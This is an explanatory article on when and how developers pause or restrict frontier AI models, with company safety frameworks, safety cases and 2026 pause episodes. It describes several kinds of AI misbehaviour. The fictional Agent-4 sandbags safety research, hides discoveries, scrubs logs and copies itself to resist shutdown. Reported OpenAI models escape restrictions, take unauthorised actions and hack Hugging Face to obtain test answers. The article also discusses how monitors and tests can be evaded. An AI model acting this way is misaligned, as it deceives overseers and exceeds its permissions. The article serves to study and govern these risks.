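# Pausing or restricting access to a frontier AI system until its plans are understood

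## What it means to cut off an AI system until it is understood

Developers of an AI system can stop it, disconnect it or limit who may use it while people find out more about its behaviour. The most difficult case begins when they suspect that a model is working towards something nobody asked for. They cannot settle the matter by reading the program, because the model learned its behaviour from data instead of having it written by a programmer. They can cut off all the model's inputs and outputs until they know what it is doing, or they can keep part of it running and monitor it.

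*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month scenario of how AI might develop, describes a fictional committee facing this choice. An invented company, OpenBrain, relies on a system called Agent-4 for most of its research. Agent-4 does better at some safety research when random noise disturbs its workings, almost as if it had been putting some effort into doing that research badly. Detectors that read its internal activity also pick up themes of deception and takeover, sometimes during unrelated work. Each oddity could have an innocent explanation. The safety team asks the company to put Agent-4 "on ice" until the team can complete further tests, and to bring back the weaker Agent-3 in the meantime. Management hesitates because the evidence is circumstantial and a Chinese competitor is only two months behind.

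After a leak to the press, the government and the company set up a joint Oversight Committee. The worried researchers ask it to stop all internal use of Agent-4, because the entire project depends on a system that may be working against them. Other researchers and executives reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that a slowdown would give away America's lead. The chief executive suggests a compromise of extra safety training and closer monitoring, at almost full speed. The scenario has two endings, and the committee votes six to four to carry on in one and six to four to slow down in the other.

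Neither vote cuts the model off completely. In the slowdown ending, the committee leaves Agent-4 running but locks the shared memory its copies used to exchange information, so they have to write to one another in English. Researchers then isolate frozen versions of Agent-4 from earlier weeks and ask each the same questions about its past research. The answers contradict one another, and the researchers work out that Agent-4 had been hiding discoveries it meant to use to shape its successor. The company shuts Agent-4 down only after learning this. In the other ending, quick fixes remove the warning signs without solving the problem.

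The scenario is fictional, so it cannot show how a real committee or model would behave. The AI Futures Project drew on about 25 tabletop exercises to write it, but did not recommend either ending. The group has since called for delaying superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In the slowdown ending, the full shutdown comes after the investigation, which depends on copies that are still running.

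### Basic terms

Agent-4 is an imaginary frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A trained model consists of a very large set of numbers called weights. Anyone who has the weights can run the model to produce output, which is called inference. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and this text is called the chain of thought. In reinforcement learning (RL), a model tries tasks and the training process adjusts it towards whatever earns reward.

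A pause is a temporary halt to the training, testing or use of a model. Unlike a cancellation, it is meant to end once some condition is met. Internal deployment is use of a model by the developer's own staff and systems, before a public release or without one. A restricted release gives the model only to chosen users outside the company, while a staged release widens access in steps, with a check between steps.

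### What can be cut

A developer can cut a model off at seven points. The table runs roughly from the narrowest cut to the widest.

| What the developer cuts | What this prevents | What it leaves possible |
|---|---|---|
| Internet access and tools (programs the model can operate) | Direct action by the model on outside systems | Conversation, and action by people who follow the model's advice |
| Public users | Harmful use by strangers | Use by chosen customers and by staff |
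| Chosen customers | All authorised use outside the company | Internal deployment, including in research and security |
| The company's own staff | New work by the model entering the company's code and decisions | Training and automated tests, in which the model still acts |
| RL training | New abilities and habits learned through reward | Use of the model in its present state |
| All inference | Any new output, and so any new action | A later restart, theft of the weights, study of the stored numbers |
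| Access to the weights | A restart by anyone without permission | Study of old records, and use of copies already held elsewhere |

Only some of these cuts include others. Limiting customer access does not restrict a model that runs on the company's own machines with internet access, and cutting off tools does not restrict a public chatbot that has none. Halting all inference also stops RL training, because a model has to run inference to attempt the tasks it is rewarded for, but halting RL training leaves the existing model available for use.

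*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, combined several of these cuts that year. The company stopped inference in its research clusters for runs that could execute code or reach the internet through tools, then judged each workload separately before letting it resume. It also paused RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and its largest planned RL run was still on hold when it published the account in August.

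Locking up the weights is the most thorough of these measures, but it works only on copies under the developer's control. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a later scenario on the AI Futures Project's blog, illustrates this weakness and presents Agent-4's resistance to being shut down as plausible. The US President orders OpenBrain to shut down every running copy, but a Chinese company already has the weights. By the time that company freezes its own copies, keeping the weights in case it changes its mind, Agent-4 has sent more copies to computers around the world. The story is again fiction, but the same limit applies to any model whose weights have been stolen or published.

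### Misuse and misalignment

Misuse is harm that a user does with a model's help. Misalignment is a mismatch between what a model pursues and what its developer intended. Both can justify the same restriction, so they are easy to confuse, but the developer needs different evidence in each case before lifting the restriction.

*AI 2027* describes a case of each. Before OpenBrain releases a cheaper model called Agent-3-mini, a third-party evaluator (an organisation outside the developer that tests a model or checks the developer's claims) trains it further on biological weapons data and finds that it looks alarmingly good at guiding amateurs. The danger in this case comes from the people who might use the model. Its safeguards work well while it runs on OpenBrain's servers, so the government worries mainly about terrorists obtaining the weights. The other case is Agent-4, which has no public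 users. The researchers who want to stop it are afraid of the system itself.

If the worry is misuse, a developer can lift a restriction once its safeguards reliably block dangerous requests, it has vetted the users, or defenders have had time to fix the weaknesses the model can find. Knowing the model's plans would add little, because a malicious user could do harm with a model that faithfully does what each user wants.

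Vetting users does not remove the danger of misalignment, because the model may do something no user requested. The natural condition for lifting the restriction is therefore an understanding of what the model was trying to do and when it would try again. An alignment audit investigates whether a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Its findings can go into a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that an activity is acceptably safe under stated conditions.

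A developer can also base a safety case on containment, by arguing that the safeguards would hold whatever the model pursued. OpenAI explained in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) why it paused staff use of a model built for long tasks and later restored it in limited form. It restored access partly because new monitoring caught considerably more of the model's unwanted actions, and the ones it missed were of low severity. OpenAI had also found that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and it trained this one to do better. The decision to resume therefore rested partly on stronger safeguards and partly on a limited explanation of the behaviour, well short of a full account of the model's aims.

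Company rules often rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability, fixed in advance, at which a developer must strengthen safeguards or halt. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model that reaches its High level until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. At the Critical level, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to deploy the model. Such thresholds matter for both misuse and misalignment, but they do not measure what a model is disposed to do. Agent-2, an earlier system in *AI 2027*, might be able to copy itself onto outside servers and evade detection, but its developers do not know whether it would.

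Both worries can also apply at once. OpenAI gave two reasons for slowing its work in August 2026. Its models had broken into another company's systems, and preliminary evidence suggested that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Explaining the break-in would not make Astra any less capable in a criminal's hands, so that risk would need a separate response, such as better vetting of customers.

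### Two senses of "plan"

A demand to keep a model cut off "until its plans are understood" could refer to plans in either of two senses. In the weaker sense, a model has a plan whenever it works out steps towards a task someone gave it. In the stronger sense, the plan serves an aim of the model's own that carries over from one task to the next.

The July 2026 incident shows why the difference matters. Models that OpenAI was testing for cyber ability got past their restrictions and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the test's answers. OpenAI (2026) concluded in its preliminary findings that the models had gone to extreme lengths for "a rather narrow testing goal", so they had a plan in the weaker sense.

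Experts disagreed about whether to call the system "rogue". In Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, rejected the word, arguing that the system had cheated to do what OpenAI asked. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, was willing to use it for behaviour so far from what OpenAI intended, but did not mean that the model had developed malicious goals of its own. He also doubted that the system had simply done as it was told, because hacking another company was clearly not an acceptable way to finish the task.

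*The Hugging Face Incident*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that a model that pursues an assigned task by unacceptable means is a standard case of misalignment, and that the absence of a separate, malicious goal is not reassuring. According to the essay, training on long tasks instils goals at several levels: succeeding at the current task, repeating the kinds of action that brought success before, and gaining abilities that are useful for tasks in general. The essay also borrows Samuel Hammond's distinction between an AI that misbehaves, as in this incident, and a true rogue AI that has escaped its servers and is acting to evade human control.

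The essay argues persuasively that a plan to obtain test answers ends with the test, but a readiness to break rules for the sake of a score can remain in the weights and reappear in the next task. Finding that the model had no aim beyond its assignment is therefore not enough to lift a restriction, though it does help the developer decide what to do. If the problem was how the model pursued its task, the developer can change the task, strengthen the surrounding barriers and train against the behaviour. If the model has a lasting aim that conflicts with the developer's, it may also have a reason to hide that aim from the people testing it, so good behaviour during the pause is much weaker evidence that the model is safe.

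"Aim" may not be the right concept. The researchers in *AI 2027* suspect that talk of a model's "true goals" is a massive oversimplification, but they have no better theory. Real developers use similar language. OpenAI told reporters that its new safety procedures would help it "understand what the model's actual goals are", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Fortune cautioned that research, including work at OpenAI's rival Anthropic, has found that the chain of thought does not always accurately reflect a model's motivations. OpenAI said it knew of this risk and had designed its training to reduce it.

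### The conflict between cutting off and studying

Investigators cannot question a model that has no input or output, or watch it work. They can still examine its weights, but researchers cannot yet read a model's goals directly from its weights, and many of their tools for studying a model's internals require it to be running. Investigators must therefore rely on old records unless the developer agrees to run the model again through a restricted, monitored channel.

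OpenAI faced this problem after the Hugging Face incident. The main model involved was an internal research prototype, which the company "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" from research access. This prevents the prototype from doing further damage, but it also means that nobody can query it to find out why it acted as it did. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two of the third-party evaluator's staff and a colleague from the safety organisation Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's premises for six days. They could not query the prototype, and OpenAI said that its own researchers could not use it either.

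Readers commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong argued about whether this was wise. One saw no good reason to keep the company's own researchers away from the model permanently. Another speculated that OpenAI was protecting research secrets. A more substantial complaint was that the study did not examine what the models would have been willing to do in slightly different circumstances. Records alone are poorly suited to that question because they contain only what a model did and wrote in the situations it met. A developer deciding whether to restart the model needs to know how it would act in situations it has not met yet.

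METR wants future investigators to have more access, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. It asks that they be able to run every model involved, try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, read complete transcripts and interview staff.

Running the model again also has limits. Before OpenAI restored staff access to its long-task model, it replayed a few situations in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards in place. OpenAI noted that a replay may not reproduce the misbehaviour, because the model's output is partly random and the original setting can't be reconstructed perfectly. One uneventful replay is therefore weak evidence that anything has changed. A capable model might also recognise the test. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 behaves well under examination because the tests are shorter and simpler than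 its daily work.

A more realistic test would have to be longer and more complicated, with tools and perhaps other copies of the model to work with. But the developer took these things away. The more of these conditions a rerun restores, the more it can establish about what the model would do in ordinary use, but the more of the original danger it also brings back.

The fictional researchers handle this by questioning isolated copies that cannot learn each other's answers. The method requires the developer to have kept dated versions of the weights, so a company that deletes a suspect model can no longer use the method on it. The method can also fail. In the later scenario, officials give isolated copies of Agent-4 and a rival model the complete records of both and have them test each other. Agent-4 has already removed the most damaging evidence from its logs, and the human scientists find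 the results ambiguous. The White House shuts Agent-4 down anyway because it judges that the model is more likely than not to be misaligned.

A developer that pauses work on an AI system can choose which work to resume first. When OpenAI began moving its paused Astra workloads into more secure environments in August 2026, it prioritized safety and alignment research, while a significant number of other workloads stayed paused.

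## Company rules on when to stop, who decides and what allows work to resume

A finding about a model can lead to a halt only if somebody has decided in advance which findings count, who must act on them and what evidence allows work to resume. The leading AI companies first wrote such rules in 2023 and 2024, mainly for releases. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compares these policies, notes that they set conditions for halting both development and deployment when a developer's safeguards cannot manage the risk. Since August 2026, OpenAI has added rules for stopping individual training runs, some of them automatically.

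### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

The current version of the framework, dated April 2025, covers only what OpenAI calls severe harm, meaning a disaster that kills or badly injures thousands of people, or one that costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks three kinds of ability that could lead to such harm and sets two thresholds for each. A model reaches the High threshold if it would significantly increase an existing danger, and the Critical threshold if it would create a new kind of danger with no ready precedent.

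| Ability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process without people |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of relevant software flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without people, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
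| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer, compared with 2024 | Outperforms human research scientists, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

The process begins with automated tests, and OpenAI sets a score for each in advance. A model that reaches that score may have crossed the threshold. To find out what a determined attacker could get out of the model, the testers use a version that almost never refuses and give it the best available tools. They still treat the result as a lower bound, because someone may later find a way to get more out of it.

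The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group can conclude that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for a deeper investigation, for example by outside experts. If the model has crossed one, staff prepare a second report listing the ways the harm could occur, the safeguards against each, how well those safeguards work and how much risk remains. The group then recommends deployment, asks for more tests of the safeguards, or finds them inadequate and proposes changes.

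The group only gives advice. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and can accept the remaining risk. The leadership can also decide without the group's recommendation, so the group cannot block a release by withholding it. The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board oversees the leadership and can review decisions and demand reports. The board can reverse a decision or order a different course.

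At the High threshold, OpenAI requires strong security during development and most other safeguards before release. That order makes sense when the main danger is misuse by customers, who have no access to the model until then. For cybersecurity, however, a High model also needs safeguards against misalignment before OpenAI's own staff use it on a large scale.

OpenAI requires safeguards for models at the Critical level to be in place during development, because these models can be dangerous before release. A model that can break into well-defended systems by itself could attack OpenAI's own infrastructure during a test, and a thief who took the weights could use it against anyone. A model that automates AI research could speed up development until people have no time to assess one version before the next arrives.

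The halting rule is the same for all three abilities. OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. In April 2025 the company had not yet written that standard, so it had no test for when development could resume. It expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level, but it had not done so by 7 August 2026, when it determined that Astra might have Critical cyber ability. Eleven days later it had still only promised a revision.

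Some Astra training and evaluation continued under stricter security, while other Astra work stayed paused. Continuing some of the work is hard to reconcile with the framework's instruction to halt development until a standard exists. It fits better with another passage, which requires additional safeguards during development for a model forecast to reach Critical. OpenAI could reasonably reply that its evidence about Astra was preliminary. Still, the written rules supported two different answers in their first real case, so the leadership had to choose.

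### How far the rewrite has got

OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it would rewrite its safety rules. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, most of the framework goes back to 2023, and models are now approaching or reaching its thresholds. The Hugging Face break-in had also exposed a weakness in how OpenAI assigned safeguards. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the company was not monitoring the model responsible. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. If a company adds safeguards only after it recognises a dangerous ability, one wrong estimate can leave a dangerous model without them.

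OpenAI had already published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May 2026 to meet legal duties in California and the European Union. It covers smaller disasters, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident, and treats loss of control as a risk of its own. At the highest of the three tiers for that risk, people monitoring a model and its chain of thought could no longer reliably tell whether it was evading human control. OpenAI described most of these tiers as exploratory. When it announced the document, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

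OpenAI has published its new rules in pieces since August. It released guidelines for training runs in September. An entry from 9 November on its *Safety* news page introduces Control Room, a system for tracking and stopping AI workloads. Nine days later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a review before a model moves from one stage to the next. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on that document, adds that models are now trained without an internet connection. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway, the work stops automatically, and OpenAI can cut off a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

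The April 2025 text appears to be the latest complete version of the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI can now stop a model much faster than it could in the summer, but it has not yet published the Critical standard that would define when development may continue.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also attach safeguards to levels of ability, but they differ from OpenAI's rules in who approves the response. *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition*, a comparison on LessWrong, describes the arrangements in 2025. At Anthropic, high-risk cases went to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that chooses some of the company's directors and has no financial stake in it. When a DeepMind model reached an "alert threshold", internal bodies such as the AGI Safety Council had to review and approve a response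 plan. The plan could include a halt, but reaching the threshold did not automatically cause one.

DeepMind extended its rules to internal use in September 2025. Until then, it had reviewed safety cases before releasing models that reached its critical levels. It now also reviews safety cases before some large-scale internal deployments, because a model that can speed up AI research may be dangerous inside the company. OpenAI reasons similarly about Critical models, but applies that reasoning to developing a model, while DeepMind applies it to deploying one that has already been trained.

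From 2023, Anthropic's policy committed the company not to train more capable models unless it had adequate safeguards for them. Version 3 of the policy, which took effect in February 2026, replaced that unconditional commitment with a promise to delay development if Anthropic both considered itself the leader of the AI race and judged the risk of catastrophe to be significant. Anthropic also separated the measures it would take alone from those it recommended for the whole industry, and promised to publish regular reports on risk.

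Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that the company would not help anyone by stopping training while its competitors raced ahead. Chris Painter of METR, who had read a draft, saw the change as a sign that methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with the models. He worried that without fixed thresholds the danger could grow gradually, with no single moment that set off an alarm.

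Kaplan's argument is strongest for misuse. If a rival already sells a model with the same dangerous ability, a pause at Anthropic does little to limit criminals. The argument is weaker for misalignment, because a company that stops a model it does not understand removes the risk from that model whatever its rivals do. Another weakness of the new condition is that a company that believes it is slightly behind has no duty to delay, and in a close race every company may believe that.

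OpenAI's framework makes a milder concession to competition. If a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly and remain more protective than the rival. OpenAI has since proposed rules that would apply to all the leading developers at once, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an article on ai-today.org. Each developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before crossing a series of agreed limits, starting with a check of how well people can monitor the model. This would answer Kaplan's objection to stopping alone, but OpenAI did not specify the first limit or how to pass the check.

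### The September guidelines for training runs

On 28 September 2026, during a pause in its most advanced training, OpenAI published guidelines that call for evidence of safety before training continues. Under the Preparedness Framework, the company looks for a dangerous ability and adds safeguards if it finds one. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* instead proposes that a developer should need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. If the training team has too little evidence, the run does not go ahead.

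The company treats full safety cases as "an aspirational north star". It acknowledges it cannot yet make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI ability brings complexity that nobody has dealt with before. It was still working on a framework that would turn the guidelines into settled rules.

According to 卜's summary in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, published by the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, a case has to cover alignment training, containment and monitoring.

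Alignment training covers the steps that make misbehaviour less likely. The team checks its training data and repairs practice tasks that a model could pass by cheating, since rewarding the cheating would teach it. It also tracks whether the model recognises when it is being tested and behaves differently. Containment covers the sandbox (the closed environment in which the model works) and the research systems around it. The team has to build several layers of security, keep attacking them to find weaknesses, and store tamper-proof records of the model's actions. For monitoring, it needs detectors that catch nearly all misbehaviour of known kinds and a deadline for responding to each urgent alert.

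Someone from another team then looks for flaws in the argument, makes a separate estimate of the risk and writes a dissenting report, which the training team has to answer. The case next goes to senior leaders, including a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), another Chinese report, adds that the leaders responsible for a run are held accountable for its safety case in their performance reviews. OpenAI also wants to be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model's output, for example as training data or as grades for another model, so that it can undo the effects.

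Two events are supposed to stop a run after it has started. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert by the deadline, the affected training pauses automatically. If staff discover something that may invalidate the safety case, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI must carry out a prepared plan to pause every run that depends on that safety case.

The automatic pause covers only unanswered alerts, and OpenAI had introduced a rule for answered ones in August. When monitoring detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. The company expects them to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Staff who are unsure therefore have to stop, which is a sensible default when wrongly continuing could do much more harm than losing an hour of training.

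OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring first flagging the activity, so under the rule a model could still have kept running for about an hour even if everyone did their job. The automatic stop that OpenAI described in November removes this delay, but only when the monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

### A small safety case and how it fails

A safety case covers a system only "in a given context", as Feakins, Habli and Morgan put it in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). Evidence about a model in a closed laboratory proves little about the same model with internet access, so a developer has to state the conditions first and argue only about those.

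Suppose a company wants to resume a paused RL run of one million practice tasks. The team fears that the model might break out of its sandbox and into somebody else's systems, and the company will accept at most 0.1 expected break-ins of this kind over the whole run. The table below uses invented figures. Its first three premises correspond to the three subjects in OpenAI's guidelines. The fourth is an assumption that the case for resuming also needs but can easily leave unstated.

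| Part of the case | What the team asserts | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Expected break-ins during the run number no more than 0.1 | The four premises together | Any change that pushes the total above 0.1 |
| Alignment | The model tries to get out in at most 1 task in 10,000 | No attempts in 30,000 realistic test tasks | The model recognises tests and behaves better in them |
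| Containment | The sandbox stops at least 99% of attempts | Repeated attacks by security staff and other models | Someone discovers a new flaw in the sandbox |
| Monitoring | Monitors catch at least 95% of attempts in time to stop them | Exercises in which staff imitate a misbehaving model | The monitors are not running on this workload, or nobody answers the alert |
| Independence | Attempts that beat the sandbox are no harder to detect than others | Exercises that attack both safeguards together | One flaw disables both |

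If the premises are true, the model makes at most 100 attempts during the run. The sandbox lets one through, and the monitors have a 5% chance of missing it. That leaves 0.05 expected break-ins, or about a 5% chance of at least one, which is within the limit.

Now suppose the team learns that the monitors were never switched on for this workload, as happened with the model that broke into Hugging Face. The other premises are still true, but the expected number of break-ins rises from 0.05 to 1. If break-ins occur independently, the chance of at least one is about 63%. The case has failed, so under OpenAI's guidelines the company should pause the run without waiting for an incident.

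The assumption that safeguards fail independently can fail with less warning. If the monitors catch 95 of the 100 attempts, as measured, but miss the one that beats the sandbox, the expected number of break-ins is again 1, even though every safeguard has met its target. This could happen if the same skill lets a model both get through a barrier and hide what it is doing. OpenAI's security changes in August addressed part of this problem by removing potentially vulnerable services that different parts of its research environment shared, and by designing its network so that breaking into one component would not be enough to reach the internet.

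The alignment premise has the weakest evidence. By a standard statistical rule, 30,000 tests with no attempts give about 95% confidence that the true rate is below 1 in 10,000. The calculation assumes that the tests are a fair sample of the real tasks and that the model behaves the same way in both. Neither assumption is safe if the model can recognise a test. RL training also changes the model, so results from the first day may no longer apply by the tenth, and the team has to repeat its tests as training proceeds. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold in August while it gathered evidence of this kind from smaller runs.

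The team can also use a failed case to work out what would allow work to resume. It could switch on the monitors, check that they work and make the original argument again, or it could ask for permission to run fewer tasks. Without monitoring, a run of 50,000 tasks would produce about five attempts and an expected 0.05 break-ins, which is still within the limit if the other premises are true.

### Who can overrule a halt

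OpenAI's guidelines make a run much easier to stop than to start, because any one reviewer can veto it and it can't go ahead until all of them accept it. Under such a rule, the four members of the fictional committee in *AI 2027* who voted to slow down and lost could have stopped Agent-4.

The chief executive's powers under OpenAI's April 2025 framework are harder to reconcile with a veto. The framework gives OpenAI's leadership all final decisions, and the leadership also appoints the Safety Advisory Group and its chair. Members serve one-year terms, and the chief executive decides whether to reappoint them. A reviewer's veto would therefore constrain the chief executive only if the finished rules removed the chief executive's power to decide alone, or if the chief executive chose to respect the veto.

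The same leadership can also change the rules. The Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed amendments and recommends whether to adopt them, but the decision follows the ordinary process, which ends with the chief executive. A company that finds a threshold inconvenient could raise it instead of overruling a particular halt. Publishing the rules makes such changes harder to hide. When Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, outsiders could compare the old and new texts and object.

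The board is the only internal body above the chief executive, but under the framework it acts mostly after decisions are made. The leadership can restart work without the board's approval, though the board can reverse that decision. The September guidelines improve the board's position somewhat, since they would give the Safety and Security Committee access to safety cases and let auditors see enough to check them. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, points out that employees made many of the important decisions around the Hugging Face incident, including how quickly to resume training and evaluation. The group argues that the nonprofit that controls OpenAI must answer for these decisions, because state attorneys general had secured commitments about this kind of choice.

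### Which conditions can be measured

Some of the conditions for stopping are simple facts, such as whether anyone acknowledged an alert before the deadline or whether a model contacted the internet. A computer can check these and stop the run automatically because they require no judgement. But these conditions are narrow, and a model could do serious harm without meeting any of them.

Capability thresholds are harder to measure. To judge whether a model can attack "many" well-defended critical systems, someone has to decide how many is enough and how good the defences must be. One of OpenAI's two tests for Critical self-improvement requires research to move five times as fast as in 2024 for several months, so the company could confirm that a model had crossed the threshold only after months of the acceleration it was worried about. The other test, whether a model outperforms human research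 scientists, could give earlier warning but depends much more on opinion.

OpenAI explains in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. This is a useful way to handle such doubt because it places the burden of proof on showing that the model is below the threshold. It does not help with the next decision, which is whether the company's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. OpenAI attaches no number to that phrase, so two reviewers could agree on all the evidence and still disagree about whether work may resume.

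Some of the vagueness in these rules reflects unsettled science, so better drafting would not remove it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), a review of the research literature, finds a notable lack of stable scientific consensus, partly because the technology changes so fast. It also finds that the practices AI developers are adopting often do not fit established risk management methods and may undermine them. A precise threshold for a model's tendency to deceive its testers, for example, could give false confidence until researchers agree on how to measure that tendency.

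### When the developer judges its own case

A training team that writes a safety case wants the run to go ahead. Its reviewers work for a company that has spent heavily on the model and may be losing ground to competitors. The dissenting report and the separate vetoes are meant to counter the pressure to proceed, and they should help when one team misses a mistake that another can see. They are less likely to correct a belief that the whole company shares. OpenAI left a model unmonitored in July because it had underestimated the model's ability, and another reviewer at the company might well have done the same.

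Reporting lines can weaken the vetoes too. According to *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety*, a newsletter from July 2026, OpenAI had put its safety teams under a vice-president of research and safety, who reports to the chief research officer. If that arrangement still holds, the safety reviewer's career depends partly on the people responsible for training the models. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) covered a Financial Times report that the company had divided its Preparedness team's work among other teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said its research leads for the main risk areas all reported to the head of safety.

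Outsiders have had trouble judging how independent the reviewers are. OpenAI did not name the members of the Safety Advisory Group when it published the April 2025 framework, as Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* pointed out. The September guidelines at least identify some of the reviewers by position, so a particular person would have to explain why a bad run went ahead. Linking safety cases to performance reviews should strengthen that responsibility, but it could also make leaders slower to report a failed premise if they think it will count against them.

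The process depends on employees being willing to tell senior colleagues that a run is unsafe. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, including Jasmine Wang, who had co-led its safety cases programme. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the company's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied leaking to the press and said their work with outside organisations was within the norms of their jobs. They warned that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak and no longer knew where the limits were. The letter gives one side of a dispute, but the fear it describes would matter even if OpenAI had good reasons for the dismissals, because employees who are afraid of losing their jobs are likely to soften their dissenting reports.

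The letter asks OpenAI to keep its promise to place outside safety auditors inside the company. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already recommended that governments help build up a body of third parties that work on safety cases, and consider using the cases to check whether companies comply with future regulation. An outside reviewer need not share the developer's assumptions or depend on it for promotion, but can judge only the evidence the developer provides.

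## The pauses of 2026: what was stopped, how fast and how work resumed

OpenAI stopped or restricted work on its own models at least four times in 2026. Each stop covered only some models or some kinds of work, and the evidence OpenAI wanted before resuming depended on what had gone wrong. The summer pause in RL training has two rows in the table because OpenAI set a separate condition for its largest planned run.

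| What OpenAI stopped | Trigger | How long | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff use of a model built for long tasks | The model got past its restrictions during limited internal use | Length not stated; over several weeks before 20 July | New safeguards that catch the behaviour staff had seen |
| All use of a research prototype | The prototype took part in the Hugging Face break-in | From July, with no end date | None in the July announcement |
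| RL training of the latest models meant for release | The break-in | Two weeks from late July | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring |
| The largest planned RL run | The break-in and the evidence about Astra | Still on hold on 18 August | Evidence of alignment from smaller runs |
| Training, testing and tool use of the most capable models | A model in training reached the internet | 20 September to 1 October | A confirmed repair and further attacks on the system by testers |

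### Staff access to the long-task model

Around May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal general-purpose model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known claim in geometry. The company had designed the model to work by itself for very long periods and gave staff limited, monitored access to it. During that use the model sometimes got past its restrictions and took unauthorised actions, and OpenAI withdrew access.

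OpenAI's tests before it gave staff the model had not revealed this behaviour. OpenAI explained that earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a barrier, while this one often kept trying. OpenAI's safety controls also checked one action at a time, so they could miss a series of steps, taken over hours or days, that each looked acceptable but led to a result no one would have approved.

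Based on that diagnosis, staff turned the failures they had seen into new tests, and found that a model that improved on those tests also behaved more safely in real use. They also built a monitor that reviews a whole session instead of single actions. If the model appears to be getting round a limit, the monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who may let the work continue if the alarm was false. Users could also see more clearly what the model had done and when the monitor had intervened.

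OpenAI restored limited access after replaying earlier failures with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards missed some actions, all of which OpenAI judged to be of low severity. In one of them, the model tried, without success or good reason, to enter computing environments belonging to other employees. OpenAI was assessing its own model, and another company might have rated that attempt more seriously.

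By 20 July OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since access returned. This is useful evidence because it comes from real work rather than a test, but it covers a short period and a restricted group of users. OpenAI had also begun to adjust the safeguards, which it had deliberately made cautious at first, to interrupt staff less often. Good behaviour under the original safeguards is weaker evidence of how the system will behave under looser ones.

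This episode is the closest of the four to an ordinary product recall. OpenAI found a fault during limited use, withdrew the model, repaired it and returned it to the same kind of users. This caused little disruption because few people depended on the model.

### The research prototype after the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July. It had deliberately left the new safeguards for long tasks off during the test that led to the break-in, to measure how capable the models were without them.

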